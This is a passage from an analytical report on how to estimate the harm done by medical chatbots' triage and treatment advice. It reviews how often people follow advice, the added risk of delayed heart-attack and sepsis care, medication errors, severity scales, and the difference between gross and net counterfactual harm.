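|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85% | 62% |
| Routine consultation | 29% | 32% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 31% | 33% |
| Emergency department | 24% | 10% |
| Ambulance | 12% | 5% |

Only 31% of conversation users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the question, and the researchers have ties to Infermedica, the company that makes Symptomate. Even so, the gap between 85% for staying at home and 24% for going to an emergency department is large enough to matter. Intentions should, if anything, overstate how often people follow advice, yet the 24% is well below the 43% to 75% for telephone callers.

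Some of these users may have been right to ignore the advice. About one in five respondents in the conversation group were told to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, a high share for a public website, and no clinician checked whether they needed to. Others may have been unable to pay for emergency care, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they did not know where anyone lived. Unlike a website, a nurse can also hear doubt in a caller's voice and argue back. The 24% figure is a fair guess at how many people follow emergency advice from a screen, but because the data can't separate these explanations, it is a poor guide to how many emergencies go untreated.

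### What goes missing in the conversation

Before people can follow a chatbot's advice, they have to give the chatbot the right information and then pick the right advice out of its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested both steps with 1,298 participants in the UK. Participants worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten, naming conditions that might explain the symptoms and choosing a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

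When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%, on average. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In about half of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, the user's first message left out some relevant details. The models also named a relevant condition in many more conversations than the users did in their final answers, so users were reading the right suggestion and passing over it. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

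These losses affect different parts of the estimate. When users leave out symptoms, P(W | C) rises above the rate in an audit that supplies every fact. When users overlook part of the reply, they follow less of the good advice and perhaps less of the bad. They can also stay home after a chatbot has correctly told them to go to hospital. The chain omits this bad outcome because the advice was right.

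The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. More knowledge alone would have left most of the gap in place, because Llama 3 and the other models already named the right condition nearly every time when given the full scenario. Models that ask better questions and give one clear instruction might close more of it. Tests with simulated patients may not show whether they do, since Bean and colleagues found that such tests did not predict how real participants performed.

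### Whether people notice that an answer is wrong

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in *NEJM AI*, found little sign that people follow wrong advice less often than right advice, as they would if they could tell the two apart. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer. The researchers then chose 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones, and showed participants ten of these at random without naming the source.

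Participants imagined themselves as the patient and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to follow each answer. The average ratings were 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and about half of their guesses were correct.

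Physicians could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a response was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the "low accuracy" group. Some answers in that group were therefore vague rather than dangerous, and participants may have had no reason to reject them. A score of 3.85 out of 5 also doesn't mean that 77% of people would follow the advice. The more useful result is that people with no symptoms of their own to go by were about as willing to follow the weaker answers as the better ones.

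Real users know they are talking to a chatbot, which may make them more careful. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a research review, people in experiments have been less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those experiments also measured intentions.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, came closest to measuring how often people follow the advice. They gave each of 600 people in Germany one case written by a real patient and asked them to choose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave any out.

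Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53% to 65%, while with ChatGPT it stayed at about 54%. ChatGPT's cautious advice seems to have helped in emergencies but hurt in cases where self-care was enough. The share of participants who recognized an emergency rose from 68% to 91%, though these percentages imply only 22 people, and the share who correctly chose self-care fell from 16% to 8%.

Among participants who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, 14 of 36 (39%) gave up the right answer after reading ChatGPT's reply, and 8 of 29 (28%) did so after reading Ada's. The combined rate was 22 of 65 (34%), with a plausible range of about 24% to 46%. ChatGPT users who changed their minds mostly moved toward more urgent care (39 people, compared with 11 who moved toward less urgent care), so the result is better evidence about over-triage than about false reassurance.

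The corresponding figures for good advice contain errors. The paper reports that 63 of 170 Ada users who had started out wrong switched after seeing correct advice, but only about 141 Ada users can have started out wrong. It also gives 38 of 52 as 57%, but the correct figure is 73%. The figures for wrong advice contain no such contradiction, but they should also be read with some caution.

### What people say they have done

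Surveys of real users don't rely on invented cases, but they can't show whether the advice was right. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans who had asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. For mental health, the figure was 58%. Many of these people probably had a minor question and never considered a visit, so the share who stayed away because of the answer must be smaller. Raynes and Maese measured this more directly, and 14% of recent users told them they had skipped a visit because of AI.

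Few users seem to have regretted taking the advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that nearly all of them found the information helpful. However, someone who recovered despite a chatbot's false reassurance would also call it helpful.

Cost and access also affect whether people can follow the advice. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said a major reason for asking a chatbot was that they couldn't afford a professional, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. These users may ignore advice to seek care even if they trust it, and they have an extra reason to accept advice to stay at home.

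### The rate when the advice is wrong

An average follow rate is almost no help in estimating how often the people endangered by wrong advice follow it. In the Australian study, patients went to an emergency department or hospital within a day after 7% of calls that had ended in self-care or other low-urgency advice. Suppose 1,000 people receive such advice and 70 go anyway, for an average follow rate of 93%. If 20 of the 1,000 are seriously ill, the 70 could include all of them, in which case nobody in danger followed the advice, or none of them, in which case everyone in danger did.

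People may follow wrong reassurance more or less often than they follow advice on average. Staying at home is free and takes no effort, and most people would like to hear that they are fine. But a seriously ill person often feels worse as the hours pass. Compared with callers who had skin problems, those with heart symptoms had about four times the odds of going to hospital against low-urgency advice, and those with bleeding or head injuries had about five times the odds. These estimates have wide ranges of uncertainty. Overall, patients who went against the advice often went late, with 39% arriving within two hours, compared with 90% of those whom the nurse had told to go.

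A person who waits eight hours and then goes to hospital has followed the advice for eight hours. The analyst can count this person as a follower with a short delay or as someone who didn't follow the advice, but must use the same definition when estimating P(I | C, W, F). Otherwise the late change of mind will reduce the harm estimate twice. In the values below, such people count as followers, and the estimate of injury accounts for the length of the delay.

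To get a central value for under-triage, it helps to separate people who already agreed with the wrong advice from people whom it persuaded:

F = a + (1 − a) × s

Here a is the share who were already planning to do what the wrong advice says, and s is the share of the others who switch to it. In the trial by Kopka and colleagues, about 15 of the 44 people who read an emergency case first chose something less urgent, so a is 34%. The share who gave up a right answer after wrong advice was also 34%, which gives s. The total share who do what the wrong advice says is then 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.34, or about 56%. Only 22 percentage points of that total are people whose minds the advice changed, which matters when estimating net harm.

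| Wrong advice | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less urgent than needed | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| See a doctor, when self-care was enough | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| Go to an emergency department, when it was not needed | 10% | 30% | 70% |

These values are judgments based on indirect evidence. For under-triage, the low value assumes that the symptoms frighten everyone into planning to seek care, and that about a third then drop that plan on the chatbot's advice. The high value is the share of Symptomate's conversation users who intended to follow self-care advice. The low end is more suitable for crushing chest pain or heavy bleeding, and the high end for emergencies that don't feel urgent.

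For needless doctor's visits, the low value comes from Symptomate users' intentions, the central value from the pooled telephone studies and the high value from the Australian callers. For needless emergency visits, the low value is the share of Symptomate's questionnaire users who intended to go. The central value lies between the 24% of conversation users who intended to go and the 39% who gave up a right answer after ChatGPT's advice. The high value is the Australian rate, which is probably too high for a chatbot because many of those callers really were ill and a nurse had told them to go.

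The rate at which people follow unsafe treatment advice should be estimated separately, and there is even less evidence for it. Tran and colleagues cite reviews in which 30% to 80% of patients kept to a prescribed treatment, but taking one tablet already at home is easier than keeping to a prescription for months. Expectations also differ between places. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants often saw advice to rest as doing nothing, and several felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. People with that expectation may follow correct self-care advice less often than the telephone studies suggest, and may follow unsafe advice to take a medicine more often. Until someone measures this, an analyst could use the full 30% to 80% range for over-the-counter medicines and much lower values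 for prescription-only ones.

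## From a wrong action to an injury

Many people who follow wrong advice recover anyway, and some die of an illness that would have killed them even with prompt care. In neither case did the advice cause the outcome. The next factor in the chain, P(I | C, W, F), is therefore a difference between two risks:

Added risk = risk after the delay or wrong treatment − risk with proper care

Estimates of this difference for delayed care come from research on how outcomes change with time to treatment. Estimates for wrong treatment come mostly from research on medication errors.

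### A heart attack, worked through

In the kind of heart attack called STEMI, after its pattern on an electrocardiogram, a clot blocks an artery and the muscle it supplies begins to die. Boersma, Maas and colleagues (1996), in *Early thrombolytic treatment in acute myocardial infarction*, describe animal experiments in which nearly half of the threatened muscle had died after 90 minutes and all of it after six hours. To measure the effect in people, they pooled 22 randomized trials that compared clot-dissolving drugs with a placebo or no such drug in 50,246 patients:

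| Time from first symptoms to joining the trial | Average | Lives saved per 1,000 treated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 0.75 hours | 65 (38 to 93) |
| 1–2 hours | 1.6 hours | 37 (20 to 55) |
| 2–3 hours | 2.2 hours | 26 (14 to 37) |
| 3–6 hours | 4.0 hours | 29 (19 to 40) |
| 6–12 hours | 8.4 hours | 18 (7 to 29) |
| 12–24 hours | 18 hours | 9 (−5 to 22) |

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain that began half an hour ago. With correct advice, he would call an ambulance and get drug treatment about 1.6 hours after the pain began. Instead, the chatbot tells him to see a doctor tomorrow, and he gets the treatment after 18 hours. Treatment saves 37 lives per 1,000 patients at the earlier time and 9 at the later one, so the delay raises his risk of death by 2.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.6 to 5.

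The cost depends on when he asks as well as how long he waits:

| Time of treatment after wrong advice | Extra deaths per 1,000 if correct advice meant treatment at 1.6 hours | Extra deaths per 1,000 if correct advice meant treatment at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | – |
| 8.4 hours | 19 | 11 |
| 18 hours | 28 | 20 |
| Never | 37 | 29 |

Not everyone who follows the advice will wait until the next day. Nobody has measured how long chatbot users with heart attacks wait, so the analyst has to assume a distribution of delays. If 40% get treatment after about four hours, 30% after eight, 25% after 18 and 5% never, the average is 18 extra deaths per 1,000 people who follow the advice, with a range from about zero to 36. At the central follow rate of 55%, 550 of every 1,000 people wrongly told to wait would do so, and about ten of them would die because of the delay.

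Subtracting the risk of death that patients face even with proper care greatly changes this estimate. In the nine largest trials, 10.5% of patients died within 35 days, so an analyst who blamed the advice for every death among people who waited would count roughly 100 deaths per 1,000 instead of 18.

The estimate probably leaves out some of the harm. The trials included only people who reached medical care alive, so they left out people whose hearts stopped and who died at home with no defibrillator nearby. Among 2,213 patients under 75 in four British hospitals, treatment saved 64 lives per 1,000 patients, and 80% of those lives were saved by resuscitation rather than by clot-dissolving drugs. The estimate also leaves out people who survive with a weakened heart.

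Treatment has also changed, and hospitals now usually open the artery with a balloon (angioplasty). Among 12,675 German patients treated this way, each ten-minute delay was associated with about three extra deaths per 1,000 in stable patients and 33 per 1,000 in patients in shock, whose hearts could no longer maintain their blood pressure. These figures apply only between one and three hours after first medical contact. Extending the rate for stable patients over 16 hours would predict more than 300 extra deaths per 1,000, but only 27 per 1,000 of these patients died in hospital from any cause.

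### Why early and late patients are hard to compare

Researchers cannot ethically assign heart attack patients to wait at home for a day, so most studies of long delays compare patients who came to the hospital early with those who came late. The two groups differ in other ways that affect survival. This confounding can make delay look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Heart attack patients who get help early can die more often than those who wait, because people who collapse get help quickly. Among 20,005 heart attack patients whom German ambulance crews took to hospital, 10.0% of those who got medical help within an hour of their first symptoms died there, compared with 4.9% of those who got it in the second hour. In the first group, 16% had suffered a cardiac arrest before reaching hospital, compared with 4% of the second. When these patients were excluded, the death rates were 4.8%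 and 4.0%.

Confounding can also exaggerate the harm of delay. Cho, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Outcomes of Patients With Late Presentation of ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, followed 5,826 South Korean patients. Within 180 days, 10.7% of those who arrived 12 to 48 hours after their symptoms began had died, compared with 6.8% of those who arrived sooner. But CRTonline's *Korean Registry* reports that the late group was about three years older on average, and lateness was not independently associated with death. For NSTEMI, the other main type of heart attack, Healio's *Delayed non-STEMI hospitalization tied to all-cause death, other poor outcomes* (2022) gives three-year death rates of 17% for patients who arrived after 24 hours and 10.5% for those who arrived earlier. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of that gap too.

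Arriving late could still be harmful despite the Korean data. Only 624 patients arrived late, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Doctors also skipped angioplasty in 6.6% of patients who arrived after 12 to 24 hours, compared with 2.3% of those who arrived earlier. If they skipped it because the patient was late, adjusting for treatment would remove part of the harm caused by the delay from the estimate.

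Comparing rows of the pooled trials' table raises a similar problem. The drugs appeared to save slightly more lives when given at four hours than at 2.2 hours, although waiting should not make them work better. Boersma and colleagues point out that people with very large heart attacks tend to seek help early, while elderly people tend to wait longer. The best evidence on short delays comes from eight trials that randomly assigned patients to get the drug before or after reaching hospital. Getting it an hour sooner, at 2.1 hours instead of 3.1, saved about 21 lives per 1,000 patients.

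An earlier analysis of the large trials found only 1.6 extra deaths per 1,000 patients for each hour of delay. It fitted a straight line, which assumes that every hour does equal damage, while Boersma and colleagues fitted a curve that is steep at the start. If a person waits until the next day, delaying treatment from 1.6 to 18 hours, the line and the curve both give about 26 extra deaths per 1,000. If a person loses 50 minutes typing questions to a chatbot, delaying treatment from 45 minutes to 1.6 hours, the line gives one extra death per 1,000 and the curve gives 21.

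### Sepsis and ordinary chest infections

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The harm from delayed treatment varies greatly even among people with the condition. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* (Im, Kang and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,035 patients at 19 South Korean hospitals. About a fifth had septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. For these patients, each hour's delay in antibiotics during the first three hours raised the odds of death by an estimated 35% (interval 1% to 81%). For patients without shock, the estimated increase was 1%, with an interval from an 18% fall to a 23% rise.

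A 35% rise in odds is smaller than a 35% rise in risk. If 25% of patients would die even with prompt treatment, a 35% rise in the odds of death brings the risk to about 31%, an increase of six percentage points.

Doctors treated the sickest patients soonest. Among those who got antibiotics within an hour, 32% had septic shock, compared with 17% of the rest. About a quarter of each group died, and the benefit of early treatment appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

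These studies measure delay from the patient's arrival at the emergency department. Wrong advice from a chatbot delays people before they arrive, when an infection may not yet have become sepsis. Relias Media's *Delaying Antibiotics in Patients with Suspected Infection Increases Risk of Septic Shock* describes a study of this earlier stage, in which each hour's delay in antibiotics raised the risk of septic shock by 4%. The Hospitalist's *Does the time to first antibiotics affect the risk of progression* reports that 7.4% of more than 74,000 patients developed septic shock in what appears to be the same study. A 4% relative increase on a 7.4% risk is about three extra cases per 1,000 patients for each hour of delay.

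Multiplying that figure by a 12-hour wait could give a misleading estimate. In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues list four common choices that can distort such results: adjusting for too few differences between patients, including very long delays, mixing patients with and without shock, and assuming that every hour has the same effect. They tested how much these choices matter using records from 104,248 adults admitted to five hospitals.

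For an ordinary cough or sore throat, waiting days for antibiotics makes little difference. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 55,682 patients from 13 studies. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics immediately for some patients and asked others to wait a few days and start only if they got worse or failed to improve. Symptoms lasted 11.4 days on average with delayed antibiotics and 10.9 days with immediate ones. Hospital admissions and deaths were less common with the delay, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Children under five had slightly worse symptoms when antibiotics were delayed.

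The same advice to wait a day could give one person an extra half day of coughing and another a 3% chance of dying. An analyst who applies the same added risk to every case of under-triage would hide this difference.

### When patients cut the delay short

The patients in Stuart and colleagues' review had already been assessed by a clinician and had instructions on when to stop waiting, which doctors call safety-netting. A chatbot user may lack both protections. "Rest at home" and "rest at home, but call an ambulance if you become short of breath" are the same level of triage, but they could lead to very different delays. An analyst should therefore use a shorter average delay when the chatbot's reply contains such a warning.

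How much worsening symptoms help as a warning depends on the disease. A person whose infection worsens may notice and still reach hospital in time. In a heart attack, much of the muscle dies while the pain stays the same. Among people who could have been treated within the first hour, waiting until hour 18 leads to 56 more deaths per 1,000, and 36 of those deaths would result from waiting only until hour four.

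People with the most alarming symptoms tend to seek help soonest. If they also have the most to lose from waiting, multiplying the average delay by the average added risk per hour will overstate the harm. But some people with dangerous illnesses have only mild symptoms and wait longest, so the calculation can also understate it. Where the data allow, the analyst should multiply each group's delay by that group's added risk per hour.

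### When the treatment is wrong

Only a small share of medication errors injure anyone. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (Bates et al., 1995) found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders on three hospital units. Five of the 530 (0.9%) caused an injury. Outside hospital, *Outpatient prescribing errors and the impact of computerized prescribing* (Gandhi et al., 2005) found errors in 143 of 1,879 prescriptions. Three of the 143 (2%) injured the patient, and another 62 (43%) could have.

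Reviewers judged about 20 errors to be potentially harmful for every one that caused harm. Physicians who call a chatbot's answer "unsafe" are also judging potential harm.

The 1% to 2% range is still a poor guide to how often bad drug advice from a chatbot causes injury. More than half of the hospital errors in Bates and colleagues' study involved a missing dose, which often does no harm, and nurses and pharmacists could catch the worst mistakes. A chatbot answer that physicians have judged unsafe is probably more dangerous than an average prescribing error, and there may be nobody to check it before the user takes the drug.

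Analysts can estimate harm better by working out the added risk for each drug and type of mistake. For doses, the size of the error matters most. One extra acetaminophen tablet rarely hurts a healthy adult, but several times the daily limit can destroy the liver. For interactions, the analyst needs the risk with and without the second drug. Suppose a blood thinner carries a 3% yearly risk of serious bleeding, and ibuprofen doubles it. A week of ibuprofen then adds about 0.06 percentage points, or one extra serious bleed for every 1,700 people who take both drugs.

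When a chatbot tells someone to stop a prescribed drug, analysts can estimate the added risk from the original trials of that drug. *Risk factors for stroke and efficacy of antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Atrial Fibrillation Investigators, 1994) pooled trials in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. About 4.5% of those not taking the blood thinner warfarin had a stroke each year, compared with 1.4% of those taking it. Stopping warfarin for a week adds about 0.06 percentage points to the risk of stroke, and stopping for a year adds 3.1. The analyst should subtract the harm from any bleeding that stopping prevents. The main unknown is how long people stay off the drug, which depends on whether a doctor or pharmacist notices.

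### A national estimate to copy, with care

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, carried a calculation of this kind through to a national total. They took the number of Americans who develop a dangerous disease each year, the share whose diagnosis doctors miss or delay, and the share of those missed patients who die or become permanently disabled. They did this for 15 diseases, including these three:

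| Disease | New cases a year | Missed or delayed | Missed and seriously harmed, as a share of all cases | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 9.8% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 5.9% | 79,000 |

The published 9.8% rate of serious harm is a share of all stroke cases, so it already includes the 17.5% error rate. Multiplying stroke cases by both rates would give 16,000 serious harms instead of 94,000.

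Adding other vascular diseases, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000. Earlier research suggested that these three groups account for 75.8% of serious harms from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided by 0.758 and estimated 795,000 serious harms a year, of which 371,000 were deaths and 424,000 were permanent disabilities. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation many times with rates drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and got totals from 598,000 to 1,023,000. Counting only each hospital patient's main diagnosis reduced the total to 549,000.

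The weakest part is the share of errors that cause serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) explain in an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, that most studies of missed diagnoses didn't record this share. Newman-Toker and colleagues therefore started with one figure, 30.8%, for every disease and scaled it according to how severe the injuries were in malpractice claims. The 30.8% comes from five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two asked physicians to recall an error, which probably brought the worst ones to mind. Two others searched records that already showed signs of trouble. The fifth relied on voluntary reports, which probably miss serious events.

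None of this shows what would have happened to the same patients with a correct diagnosis, so Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer to say that errors contributed to the harm. They also think the lower total of 549,000 is probably closer to the truth, because a missed illness that killed or disabled a patient would usually be listed as the main diagnosis. Autopsy data support the lower figure. Misdiagnosis accounts for 14.1% of American deaths in the main estimate and 9.8% in the lower one, while hospital autopsy studies suggest 8.4%.

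The missing comparison matters even more for a chatbot estimate. According to Newman-Toker and colleagues' figures, about half of missed heart attacks end in death or permanent disability. If deaths make up 47% of those harms, as they do overall, about 25% of missed heart attacks end in death. The clot-drug trials suggest that an 18-hour delay adds 2.8 percentage points to the death rate. Patients whom a doctor wrongly sends home may go untreated for much longer than 18 hours, which could explain part of the gap. But some of the 25% would have died even with prompt treatment, and an analyst who used 25% as P(I | C, W, F) could overstate deaths from a day's delay about ninefold.

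The structure of the estimate is still worth copying, with two changes. A chatbot estimate needs to include a follow rate and to use an added risk instead of the share of missed patients who did badly.

### Scoring severity

Analysts can grade the severity of harm with one of several published scales. The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. The harm scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has similar levels but gives more weight to how the injury affects daily life. The NCC MERP index, from an American council on medication errors, runs from A, a situation that could lead to an error, to I, an error that contributed to a death. Only categories E to I involve harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues used an insurance scale for malpractice claims and counted levels 6 to 9, from significant permanent injury to death, as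 serious.

Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, measure the amount of healthy life lost:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a disability × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compares the toll of diseases across countries, derives its weights from surveys in which people judge which of two states of health is better.

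Suppose a chatbot tells a 70-year-old woman to stop her warfarin because she bruises easily. She has a stroke that leaves one arm permanently weak, and lives 10 more years instead of 14.

| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Severe | Shorter life and lasting loss of function |
| AHRQ | Severe | The injury interferes significantly with daily life |
| NCC MERP | G | Permanent harm |
| Malpractice scale | 6 or 7 | Depends on whether the reviewer treats it as loss of a limb or as brain damage |
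| DALYs | 4.7 | 4 years lost + 10 years × 0.07 |

The first four scales rank injuries but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so a "severe" injury can't be counted as a fixed number of "mild" ones. DALYs can be added together, but they count a death at 80 as a smaller loss than a death at 30, which some people reject as unfair to older people.

A severity level also doesn't show how likely the injury is. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, had clinicians apply the WHO levels to bad recommendations that an inexperienced doctor might make in difficult hospital cases. They then measured how often language models repeated those recommendations after reading the doctor's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o repeated 78% of those in the "death" category, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated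 11%. A recommendation in that category could kill one in five patients or one in 5,000, so the analyst still has to estimate the share.

### Harm from over-triage

Newman-Toker and colleagues left out the harms of needless testing and treatment, which are the main harms of over-triage. Each needless visit carries a small risk, but there can be many of them. A healthy person who goes to an emergency department may have a scan that shows a harmless abnormality, and then need more tests to rule out cancer. A doctor may prescribe antibiotics just in case, and their risks include allergic reactions, organ damage and *C. difficile*, a serious bowel infection, according to Relias Media.

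The US Food and Drug Administration puts the added risk of fatal cancer from a CT scan with a dose of 10 millisieverts at about one in 2,000. If a chatbot needlessly sends 1,000 people to hospital and 100 of them have such a scan, the expected number of cancer deaths is 0.05, or about 0.8 DALYs at 15 years lost per death. A week of worry for all 1,000 adds about 0.6 DALYs, using the Global Burden of Disease project's weight of 0.03 for mild anxiety disorders. If 1,000 people waited at home with a heart attack, they would lose about 270 DALYs, based on the 18 extra deaths estimated earlier and the same 15 years lost per death. On these rough assumptions, one person who waits at home with a heart attack loses as much healthy life as about 200 people who make a needless hospital visit.

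That ratio leaves out financial costs. AHRQ put the average cost of an American emergency visit at $530 in 2017, so 1,000 needless visits would have cost about $530,000. Patients may pay part of the bill, and someone who has paid for one false alarm may be slower to act on the next warning.

It also leaves out the harm that crowding in emergency departments does to other patients, who may never have used a chatbot. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) estimates one extra death for every 82 English patients who were still waiting for a bed six to eight hours after arriving. But people with minor problems seldom need a bed, and they seem to delay others only slightly. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (Schull and colleagues, 2007) found that in Ontario,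 ten extra patients with minor problems in an eight-hour period lengthened sicker patients' stays by about five minutes. An analyst should therefore count crowding separately, using local hospital figures, and shouldn't assume that every needless visit delays an admission.

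## Choosing the comparison: what people would have done without the chatbot

The chain compares wrong advice with proper care, so it estimates gross harm. To estimate net harm, an analyst also has to know what people would have done without the chatbot. Whether the chatbot does more harm than good can depend on that alternative.

### How gross and net harm can disagree

Suppose 1,000 people having heart attacks consult a chatbot, and it wrongly tells 200 of them that they can wait. As in the estimate of the follow rate, 34% would have waited on their own judgment, and wrong advice persuades 34% of the others to wait. Suppose also that, among those who would have waited, right advice persuades half to go to hospital.

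| Advice | Would have gone to hospital anyway | Would have waited |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200 people) | 132, of whom 45 now wait | 68, who all still wait |
| Right (800 people) | 528, who all still go | 272, of whom 136 now go |

After wrong advice, 113 people wait. At 18 extra deaths per 1,000 people who wait, about two of them die because of the delay. But the chatbot sends 136 people to hospital who would have stayed at home. Compared with no chatbot, 91 fewer people wait and between one and two fewer die.

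Changing the comparison can reverse this result. If the same people would otherwise have rung a nurse who got 900 of them to hospital, wrong advice would keep 61 people away and right advice would send only 40 more. The chatbot would then cause net harm, even though its answers were the same.

The 68 people who would have waited anyway are the hardest to classify. The chatbot gave them wrong advice, and right advice would have sent about half of them to hospital, but they are no worse off than if they had never used it. A developer looking for faults to fix, or a regulator collecting reports of injuries, should count them, because better advice could have prevented some of their injuries. Subtracting the people the chatbot helped would hide the faults. A government deciding whether the service should exist needs an estimate of net harm, because closing it would affect everyone who uses it.

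### Counterfactual harm

A person suffers counterfactual harm if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this idea into a statistical measure. The measure compares each person's outcome with the one that would have followed a default action, then adds up the losses as harm and the gains as benefit. Net harm is total harm minus total benefit.

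Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it.

Outcome data cannot show whether a particular patient is in that 10%, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Even a very large trial would show only that 80% survive with treatment and 50% without it, which could be true whether the treatment harms nobody or harms 20% of patients. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how the treatment works. Similarly, if a man dies at home after a chatbot tells him to rest, his death record can't show whether he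 would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, or whether going would have saved him. An analyst can only estimate these probabilities for a group of such men.

The result also depends on the default action. When measuring the harm of a medicine, Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default, which resembles the comparison for a chatbot's net harm. When judging a negligent decision, they suggest standard clinical practice, which resembles the comparison for gross harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead defines harm using a default utility, a level of wellbeing with which the outcome is compared. If that level were the health a person could expect after competent advice, some of the 68 people who would have waited anyway could count as harmed.

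### Whether benefits to some people excuse injuries to others

The main objection to using net harm is that it offsets injuries to some people with benefits to others. In the example, the 45 people who stayed away from hospital because of the chatbot gain nothing from the 136 others who went because of it. If a one-line warning would have protected the 45, the benefit to others does not justify leaving it out.

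The objection is right about avoidable errors, but it doesn't follow that the service should close. Closing it would leave the 136 at home, and their injuries would matter just as much, even though nobody could identify them. An analyst should therefore report harm and benefit separately, and compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself as well as with no chatbot.

A decision-maker can also give harm more weight than benefit. Richens and colleagues do this by multiplying harm by 1 + λ, where λ measures how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. The chatbot in the example would still be worth having unless an injury it caused counted about three times as much as one it prevented. We can't determine from data how large λ should be, and a developer who knows how to prevent an injury and doesn't is at fault whatever value is chosen.

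### People's own judgment

Many people would have decided for themselves whether to seek care. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the answers of 91 Americans without medical training to the 45 vignettes from Semigran and colleagues' audit. The participants recognized 67.5% of the emergencies and called only about 10% of the other cases emergencies. They were much more cautious about minor complaints, judging that more than half of the self-care cases needed professional care. Men missed 38% of emergencies and women missed 24%.

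Overall, the participants were correct 61% of the time, about as often as the symptom checkers in that audit, but they recognized fewer of the emergencies, according to *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*.

Estimates of how well laypeople judge medical cases depend on which cases they are given and how their answers are scored. In their 2025 review, Kopka and colleagues found that laypeople recognized 57.5% to 78.6% of emergencies across three studies. The highest figure comes from *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, which used cases from real patients. Participants' scores on emergencies in that study varied widely, probably because each person saw very few emergencies.

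The lowest figure appears to come from *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), in which 5,000 American adults each received one of 48 short cases. The paper's main result for emergencies is higher, at 87%, because "see a doctor within a day" also counted as correct. This difference in scoring accounts for a gap of almost 30 percentage points, so a fair comparison of a chatbot with laypeople needs the same cases and the same scoring for both.

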